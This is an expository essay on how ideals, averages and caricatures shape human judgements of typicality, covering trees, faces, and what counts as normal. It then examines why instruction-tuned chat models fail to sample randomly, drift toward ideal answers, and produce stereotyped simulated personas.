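Lynch and colleagues asked 24 tree experts and 20 students to rate 48 kinds of tree found around Chicago. The experts were landscapers, taxonomists and people who maintain trees in parks. The researchers estimated how similar each tree was to the others from the way experts had grouped them in an earlier task. They also counted how often experts had put each tree in a group of "weed trees", which grow where nobody wants them, drop weak branches or make a mess.

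The experts gave high ratings to tall trees and low ratings to weedy ones. With other factors held constant, the correlation with the ratings was −0.59 for weediness, 0.54 for height and 0.35 in magnitude for similarity to other trees. (The paper describes these figures as percentages of the variance explained, but those percentages are the squares of the correlations, which are 35%, 29% and 12%.) Removing similarity from a model with all the factors reduced the explained variance only from 69% to 65%.

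Lynch and colleagues say that the best trees were of extreme height, but the heights they list suggest something milder:

| Group of species | Average height |
|---|---|
| Ten best-rated by experts | 60 feet |
| All 48 | 51 feet |
| Ten worst-rated by experts | 29 feet |

The highest-rated trees were somewhat taller than average, and the lowest-rated were much shorter. The two tallest species, the eastern cottonwood and the little-leaf linden, ranked only 29th and 22nd. Weediness may explain the cottonwood's rank, but no expert had called the linden a weed tree. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a dislike of small trees at least as much as an admiration for very tall ones.

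The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar the trees were, with a correlation of 0.88. However, they rated the Amur maple highest, though few of them had heard of it. They probably assumed it resembled other maples. The experts ranked it 46th, and it grows to only about 17 feet.

Ratings also depended on the kind of experience the experts had. Height and weediness both predicted the ratings given by landscapers and taxonomists. For maintenance workers, who have to deal with fallen branches, weediness was by far the strongest predictor and height had no reliable effect. The study included only five taxonomists, though, so the differences between groups of experts are uncertain.

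Burnett, Medin and colleagues (2005) found that Menominee and European American fishermen in Wisconsin also considered the most desirable fish the most typical, even after the analysis accounted for how similar the fish were to one another. When the two groups valued different fish, they also tended to consider different fish typical.

### What counts as normal

Ideals also affect what people call normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. Each person estimated only the average, ideal or normal amounts, so nobody could choose a normal amount by picking a number between their own average and ideal estimates.

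| Quantity | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.6 | 27.3 | 2.3 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 18.5 | 4.0 |

The normal amount was between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, whereas chance would give about a third of them. But the ideal's influence varied greatly. People thought it normal to tell about a third as many lies as the average person tells, while the normal delay at the doctor's was slightly longer than the average one.

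These are group averages, so they could be misleading. If half of the group took "normal" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal, the group's answer would fall between the two even though nobody's did. Bear and Knobe could check each person's answer in an experiment with an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked, and then adjusted a picture to look like a normal one. Individual answers fell between the average and the ideal 47% of the time, which is more than chance.

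Other participants adjusted the picture to look like an average stagnar. Their answers moved slightly away from the ideal length, so the ideal didn't affect "normal" just by making people misjudge the average.

The same mixture affects typicality. Bear and Knobe wrote descriptions of six members of each of eight categories, including grandmothers, dogs and salads. Ratings of how average each description was explained 50% of the variation in typicality, and adding ratings of how ideal it was raised this to 87%. The grandmother rated most average baked and read, loved her grandchildren, and was occasionally grumpy. People rated a sweet grandmother who knitted and told stories as less average but more typical. However, one of the three typicality questions asked whether she was a "good example" of a grandmother, which some people may have taken to mean an example of a good grandmother.

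### Caricatures are easier to recognise

An extreme value may represent a category because it serves a purpose, as an ideal does, or because it distinguishes the category from others, as a caricature does. Tree experts rarely mentioned any benefit of height, so Lynch and colleagues suggest that height may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. If so, the experts' best examples of trees are partly caricatures. But typicality rose with height across the whole range, not only near the boundary with shrubs.

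Faces make it possible to create caricatures with a simple formula. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987) used a computer program that compares a line drawing of a face with an average face and multiplies the differences:

$$x'=\bar x+k\,(x-\bar x)$$

Here x is the list of positions of points on the drawing, and x̄ is the list of positions on the average face. Setting k above 1 makes a caricature, and setting it between 0 and 1 makes an "anticaricature" that is closer to the average. StyleGAN's truncation uses the same formula with values of k below 1.

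People recognised caricatures of people they knew faster than accurate drawings, and accurate drawings faster than anticaricatures. But when asked for the best likeness, they preferred much less exaggeration than in the strong caricatures they recognised quickly, with an estimated optimum of about 16%.

### When a contrast favours the extreme

Exemplar models can explain why caricatures are easy to classify. Suppose one category has members at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and another has members at −1, −2 and −3. With λ = 1, the formulas above give the following results for the first category:

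| Test item | Total similarity to the category | Probability of choosing the category |
|---|---|---|
| Average, at 2 | 1.74 | 95.9% |
| Caricature, at 4 | 0.55 | 98.2% |

The caricature is less similar than the average to members of its own category, but it is even less similar to members of the other category. Someone who remembered the members of both categories would therefore find the average more familiar but classify the caricature more reliably, without needing to store either one.

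Palmeri and Nosofsky (2001) had people judge how similar dot patterns were and used the answers to draw a map in which similar patterns are close together. Each prototype was the average of its category's dot positions, but it was at the edge of the map, away from the other categories. The advantage for prototypes in dot-pattern experiments may therefore be partly an advantage for extreme items, and an exemplar model can reproduce that advantage.

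Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky (2003) argued that the balance between average and caricature depends on how closely people relate the categories. In their study, a caricature differed from its category's average in the direction away from the other categories. The researchers varied the category labels and the order of the examples to get learners to either contrast the categories more or treat them as more separate. Learners classified the caricature relatively well when they contrasted the categories, and the average relatively well when they treated them as separate.

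Contrast between categories can also distort memory. Davis and Love (2010) taught people categories that differed along a continuous dimension and later asked them to recall each category's average member. People who had learned to tell two categories apart remembered each average as further from the other category than it really was, and so closer to a caricature.

The best representative of a category can therefore depend on which other categories people learn with it. If someone learns about wolves alongside foxes, the most recognisable wolf may be an especially large one, but large size would not help distinguish a wolf from bears. Guided image models drift toward the extremes of a class for a similar reason, though they use scores rather than memories.

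### Attractive faces

Facial attractiveness was once an important example of people preferring the average. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), Langlois and Roggman digitally blended photographs of students into composites of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 faces. Raters found the composites of 16 and 32 faces more attractive than the individual faces were on average.

Blending photographs also smooths the skin and makes faces more symmetrical, so this result alone doesn't show that an average shape is attractive. It also doesn't show that the average is the most attractive face possible. If most individual faces deviate from the optimum in different directions, blending them will produce a more attractive face even if the average isn't the optimum.

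Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994) tested this with two composites, one of 60 women's faces and one of the 15 of them that raters had found most attractive. Raters preferred the composite of 15. Exaggerating its differences from the composite of 60 by 50% (k = 1.5 in the formula for caricatures) made raters like it even more. Smoother skin can't explain the first preference, because blending more faces makes skin look smoother, and the composite of 60 blended four times as many.

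DeBruine, Jones and colleagues (2007) ran five experiments to separate attractiveness from averageness. Moving faces further from the average, in the direction that distinguishes highly attractive faces, could make them look more attractive but less normal.

Both findings can be true. Most faces differ from the average in many ways that people find neutral or unattractive, so moving a random face toward the average usually improves it. But a few differences are attractive, and averaging removes those too. The most attractive face would therefore be average in most respects and a caricature of attractive faces in a few. Consensus proteins can be more stable than natural ones for a similar reason.

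### Which member supports an inference

In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Rein, Goldwater and Markman asked people how strongly a fact about one member of a category suggested that the whole category shared it. They compared average and ideal members of both natural and artificial categories. Average members supported stronger inferences, even in categories where people rated the ideal member as more typical.

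This makes sense if people use category members for different purposes. A food with no calories is unlike most diet foods, so someone can learn little from it about whether most of them contain a certain vitamin. That ideal is more useful to someone choosing what to eat on a diet. Someone who only needs to tell one category from another benefits most from a member that exaggerates the difference.

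### What comes to mind first

Researchers can ask people for any example, rather than the best one, and see how the answers are distributed. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (*What Comes to Mind?*, 2018) asked people for the first number they thought of for quantities such as daily hours of television. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the average answer was between what other people considered average and what they considered ideal.

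One experiment tested how frequency and goodness combine, using an invented hobby called "flubbing" and 400 people divided into four groups. Each group saw how many minutes 100 people had spent flubbing in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some groups learned that flubbing is healthy and others that it is harmful. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, people who thought it harmful said 34 on average, and people who thought it healthy said 60, although the frequencies were the same.

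The answers fit a product of frequency and goodness better than a weighted sum:

$$P(x)\propto f(x)\,g(x)+C$$

Here f(x) is how often the amount x occurs, g(x) is how good it is, and C is a small constant that lets any amount come to mind occasionally. Suppose that people watch one, three or six hours of television, with the following frequencies and invented goodness scores:

| Hours | Frequency | Goodness | Product | Chance of coming to mind (C = 0) |
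|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 39% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 52% |
| 6 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 9% |

The average falls from 3.8 hours to about 2.5, which is closer to the ideal of one hour. An amount that is ideal but never occurs has a product of zero, whereas with a weighted sum it could still come to mind often. The responses were about 10^32 times as probable under the best version of the product as under the best version of the sum, even though the sum had two more adjustable numbers. The product also has the same form as the density that guidance was meant to sample, with goodness in place of a classifier's confidence.

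It is less certain that goodness has a special effect. In a follow-up with 101 people, some saw the altitude at which each person flubbed instead of how healthy the amount was. The first amount that came to mind averaged 41 minutes for them, compared with 35 for people who saw health information. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The first thing that comes to mind also differs from what people expect to draw at random, at least for adults. *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2024) describes two experiments in which people learned whether longer or shorter versions of a fictional tool worked better. According to a fuller summary by Kominsky and Knobe, children's answers leaned toward the best tool whether they were asked for the first one that came to mind or for a random sample,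 while adults ignored how good the tools were when asked for a random sample. The journal version, *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*, reports 397 children aged 4 to 9 and 189 adults. So adults can apparently keep the frequencies separate from the ideal, but they don't when they say what comes to mind first.

### Drawing samples from a person's category

Sanborn and Griffiths developed a way to sample from a category in someone's mind without asking the person to produce examples. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), a computer shows two items, and the person picks the one that better fits the category. The computer then randomly changes the chosen item, and the person chooses again, between the old and new versions. This is similar to the algorithm behind power sampling, except that a person decides whether to accept each change.

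The method assumes that people choose in proportion to how probable each item is in the category. If x is the current item and x′ the new one, the person accepts x′ with probability

$$A(x\to x')=\frac{p(x'\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)+p(x'\mid c)}$$

Suppose that one drawing of a horse is three times as probable as another in someone's idea of a horse. The person picks the more probable drawing 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. If the first drawing comes up as the current item three times as often as the second, the moves in both directions balance, because 3 × 25% equals 1 × 75%. In general, the balance holds because

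$$p(x\mid c)\,A(x\to x')=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(x'\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)+p(x'\mid c)}$$

and the right-hand side stays the same if one swaps x and x′. This requires the computer to propose a change and its reverse equally often. After enough choices, the current item is a sample from p(x|c).

Sanborn and Griffiths first checked the method on categories they had taught people, where they knew the right distribution, and then used it with stick figures of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. The average of the samples gives the category's central tendency, and their spread shows how much variety the person accepts. Asking the person only for the best horse would not show how much horses vary or which features tend to go together.

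The results depend on how consistently people choose. If the person in the example picks the more probable drawing 90% of the time instead of 75%, it comes up nine times as often as the other instead of three times. Nine is the square of three, so the samples come from a power distribution with α = 2. Someone who always picks the more probable drawing would move toward a mode and stay there, and the method would become a search for the best example.

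The wording of the question could also matter. If people choose the "better" horse partly by how good a horse it would be, the method samples from a mixture of the probable and the ideal, as people seem to do when they name the first number that comes to mind. Asking which drawing is more likely to show a randomly chosen horse might avoid this with adults, since adults ignored the ideal when Kominsky and colleagues asked them for a random sample.

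## Do chat models answer with the average, the ideal or a stereotype?

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its developers then train it on example answers to instructions, and usually also on people's choices between pairs of answers. This training changes the model's probabilities, so its answers are much less varied than the base model's, even with plain sampling at a temperature of 1.

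Less variety is one of three changes that are easy to confuse. Suppose people in one group watch an average of two hours of television a day and people in another group watch four, with a standard deviation of one hour in each group. Suppose also that one hour would be ideal. A model that simulates members of both groups could go wrong in three ways:

| Answers | First group's average | Second group's average | Standard deviation within a group |
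|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of variety | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Shift toward the ideal | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Exaggerated group difference | 1 | 5 | 1 |

### One answer instead of a random draw

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for random answers with stated probabilities. They made 200 separate calls for each request, at a temperature of 1.

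| Request | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A with 70%, B with 30% | A, 100% |
| 1 or 5, with 50% each | 1, 100% |
| A number from 1 to 5, all equally likely | one number, 94% |
| A random whole number from 1 to 100 | 42, 78% |
| A coin flip | heads, 85% |

With the probabilities of A and B swapped, GPT-4o returned B every time. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. In the first request, the logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, so the temperature T that would give the right proportions satisfies

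$$e^{14.75/T}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T=\frac{14.75}{\ln(7/3)}\approx 17$$

OpenAI allows temperatures up to 2, at which B would still come up only about once in 1,600 calls.

Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46% of calls, which is much lower than 94% but still more than twice the 20% expected from a uniform choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

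Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar failures in Google's Gemini models and in Qwen3, and showed how they could do harm. They told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each call. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time, server B 30%, and the other two almost never. An attacker who knows these frequencies will choose the least guarded server and succeed with probability

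$$1-\min_i p_i$$

where p_i is the share of inspections that server i gets. That is 99.9% here, compared with 75% if the inspections were really random. Temperatures from 0 to 10 didn't solve the problem, and neither did turning off the models' reasoning. The strongest models could, however, turn random numbers that the researchers supplied into samples from a requested distribution.

GPT-4o could also state the right distribution when Jang and colleagues asked for it. They measured errors by the total variation distance between the requested distribution P and the returned one Q:

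$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Always answering A in the first request gives an error of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five requests, single answers had an average error of 0.52, and the best of seven corrective prompts lowered it only to 0.43. Asking for 20 draws in one reply, or for the probabilities themselves, lowered it to 0.03.

The lists of 20 weren't random either. For each request, ten separate lists had almost the same order, and the lists of coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. Lists like these are useful for getting the right proportions, but not an unpredictable sequence.

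### How training narrows the distribution

Base models did better at single draws, though not well. The table shows the average error on five requests.

| Model | Base | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples and the trained models none, so this comparison alone is not quite fair. They therefore took the base version of Qwen2.5 and added different fractions of the weight changes from its instruction training, keeping the prompt the same. The error rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and to 0.52 with 125% of them. Further training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error.

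Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data, arguing that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence for this bias: raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when they are equally correct.

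A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Preference training usually aims for a high average rating r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting distribution π₀. The best distribution for this goal is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the rating of an answer y is its quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, b log π₀(y). Substituting this gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+b/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

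Among equally good answers, this is a power distribution with α = 1 + b/β. With b = 0.3 and β = 0.1, α is 4. If the starting model produced three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the trained model would produce them 87%, 11% and 2% of the time. Plain sampling from the trained model is then equivalent to sharpened sampling from the starting model.

Typicality bias can't be the only cause. Mistral's model lost much of its variety even though its developers say they trained it on example answers, without preference learning. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on examples, to 0.41 after training on preferences and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training on examples therefore added about as much error as training on preferences.

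Training on examples does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out too varied, and that fine-tuning on suitable data can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random using those probabilities as weights. An ordinary program can make the draw, so the randomness doesn't have to come from the chat model.

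A chat model asked for one joke tends to give the most familiar one. But even a familiar kind of joke list contains several different jokes, so a model asked for a list can give varied jokes in a single reply, even if it varies little from one reply to the next.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center's US surveys. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe a person to the model, including age, race, income and party, and ask for that person's answer. Combining the answers of 100 simulated people per question gave an average error of 0.46 against the real answers. Verbalized sampling had an error of 0.23, and the researchers' own very similar prompt had 0.22, with one call per question instead of 100. Matching the descriptions to Pew's actual respondents did not reduce the error of the simulated answers.

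An error of 0.22 is still large, because it means 22% of the probability is on the wrong answers. Nobody can check the figure for a population without a real survey. Stated probabilities may also be unreliable for other reasons. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asks models how travellers would choose among 300 airports, cites earlier evidence that language models handle numerical probabilities poorly.

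Asking for probabilities may not help if the goal is only to get many different answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with one that just asks for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. The table shows the share of those correct answers found when each method could list up to 100.

| Model | Asking for all answers | Verbalized sampling |
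|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 77.6% |

A model scores well on this test by giving many distinct answers, and on the survey test by giving answers in the right proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues that restoring variety is no substitute for matching a particular distribution. A model that answers A and B equally often is more varied than one that always answers A, but if the request was for 90% A and 10% B, its error is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the model that always answers A.

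### A shift toward the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, adapted the human studies of averages and ideals to language models. They asked three questions about each of 500 quantities, in separate conversations. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". They treated the answer to the last question as a sample. They asked GPT-4 each question ten times at a temperature of 0.8 and averaged the answers.

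If A is the stated average, I the ideal and S the sample, the shift toward the ideal is

$$\delta=(A-S)\times\operatorname{sign}(A-I)$$

The shift is positive if the sample lies on the same side of the average as the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. The shift is 0.11 hours, or about 7% of the distance from the average to the ideal.

Of the 444 quantities with usable answers and an ideal different from the average, 304 (68%) had a positive shift, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Base models showed the effect too. In five pairs of Llama models, instruction training raised the share of positive shifts by 3 to 11 percentage points, for example from 61% to 72% for Llama 3 8B. So instruction training seems to strengthen a tendency that was mostly present in the base models.

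The count is hard to interpret because it records only the direction of the shift. Sivaprasad and colleagues also list GPT-4's answers for 36 quantities from an earlier human study, and these look strange. For calories eaten in a day, the average is 2,400, the ideal is 2,000 and the sample is 3.7, which counts as a shift toward the ideal even though it is far below it. Of the 36 samples, 32 are between 2 and 6, whether the question is about minutes, percentages or dollars.

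A habit of answering with small numbers could produce many of these shifts, because the ideal amount of most things on the list (lies, parking tickets, drunk drivers) is below the average. When the ideal was below the average, 22 of 30 samples were also below it, but when the ideal was above the average, only two of six samples were above it. The finding that GPT-4's shifts had no correlation with people's (−0.02) comes from the same answers, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4's ideals differ from human ones.

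Loss of variety can also look like a shift toward the ideal. In the earlier example of journey times, the mean is 34 minutes and the mode is 23.4. If a model always gave the mode, anyone who considers a short journey ideal would see that its answer was well below the mean and read this as a shift toward the ideal. Averaging ten of the model's answers would still give 23.4 minutes.

In a medical test in the same paper, GPT-4 was told to act as a doctor and given 35 sets of symptoms. It chose a recovery time on the ideal side of its own stated average 26 times, and its ideal was usually shorter than the average. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that such a model could discharge patients too early. That danger is the same whatever the cause, but the ideal may not be responsible. If a few patients take very long to recover, the most common recovery time would be shorter than the average, and GPT-4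 could be choosing that time instead.

An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" avoids most of these problems. The prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number had a grade from A+ to D− next to it. The researchers changed only the grades, then asked GPT-4 for the average and for a sample, 100 times each.

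| Grading | Average reported by GPT-4 | Average of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| More hours are better | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours are better | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| About 45 hours is best | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The hours came from the same distribution each time, so a tendency to give small numbers can't explain the difference between the rows. GPT-4 also reported the average correctly, and its samples showed no significant shift when the grades were random or absent. The shift persisted when the prompt warned against it.

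The size of the shift was erratic, though. When the mean was 445 hours, the samples averaged 489 if more was better and 442 if less was better, so the larger shift was now upward. The wording could also explain the shift, since someone who sees a list of graded amounts and is told to "pick a sample number" might reasonably pick a good one. Several other wordings gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

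### Simulated people and stereotypes

A model that simulates a member of a group may give a stereotypical answer rather than the group's average or ideal one. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure this. They call a simulation a caricature if its answers are easy to tell apart from those of an unspecified person and exaggerate the traits associated with the group. GPT-4's simulations were especially prone to caricature when the group was political or marginalised, or when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

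Later work suggests that some of this may come from lost variety. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, 57% of the pairings of a simulated person with a question gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) also found that training on preferences reduced the variety of simulated individuals' concepts, such as which colours they associate with words, though it tested only models with about 7 billion parameters.

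If every simulated member of a group gives the group's most common answer, a small difference between groups can become total or disappear. Suppose two groups differ by 20 percentage points on each of two policies:

| | Support in group A | Support in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| First policy, most common answer only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
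| Second policy, real people | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Second policy, most common answer only | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Under the first policy the simulation looks like a crude stereotype, and under the second it seems to ignore group differences. The model can produce both results without having learned an exaggerated picture of either group. This could help explain why the evidence on group differences is mixed. Jang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues in which the differences between simulated groups collapsed instead of growing.

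Jang and colleagues also tried to restore some variety by randomly changing the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.36. On 25 questions with enough data, they compared the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans with the real gap. The simulated gap was in the right direction for 76% of the questions, up from 64%, and its correlation with the real gap rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The added variety therefore made the differences between the simulated parties more realistic, which random noise would not have done. But about a quarter of the gaps were still in the wrong direction, so lost variety explains only part of the error.
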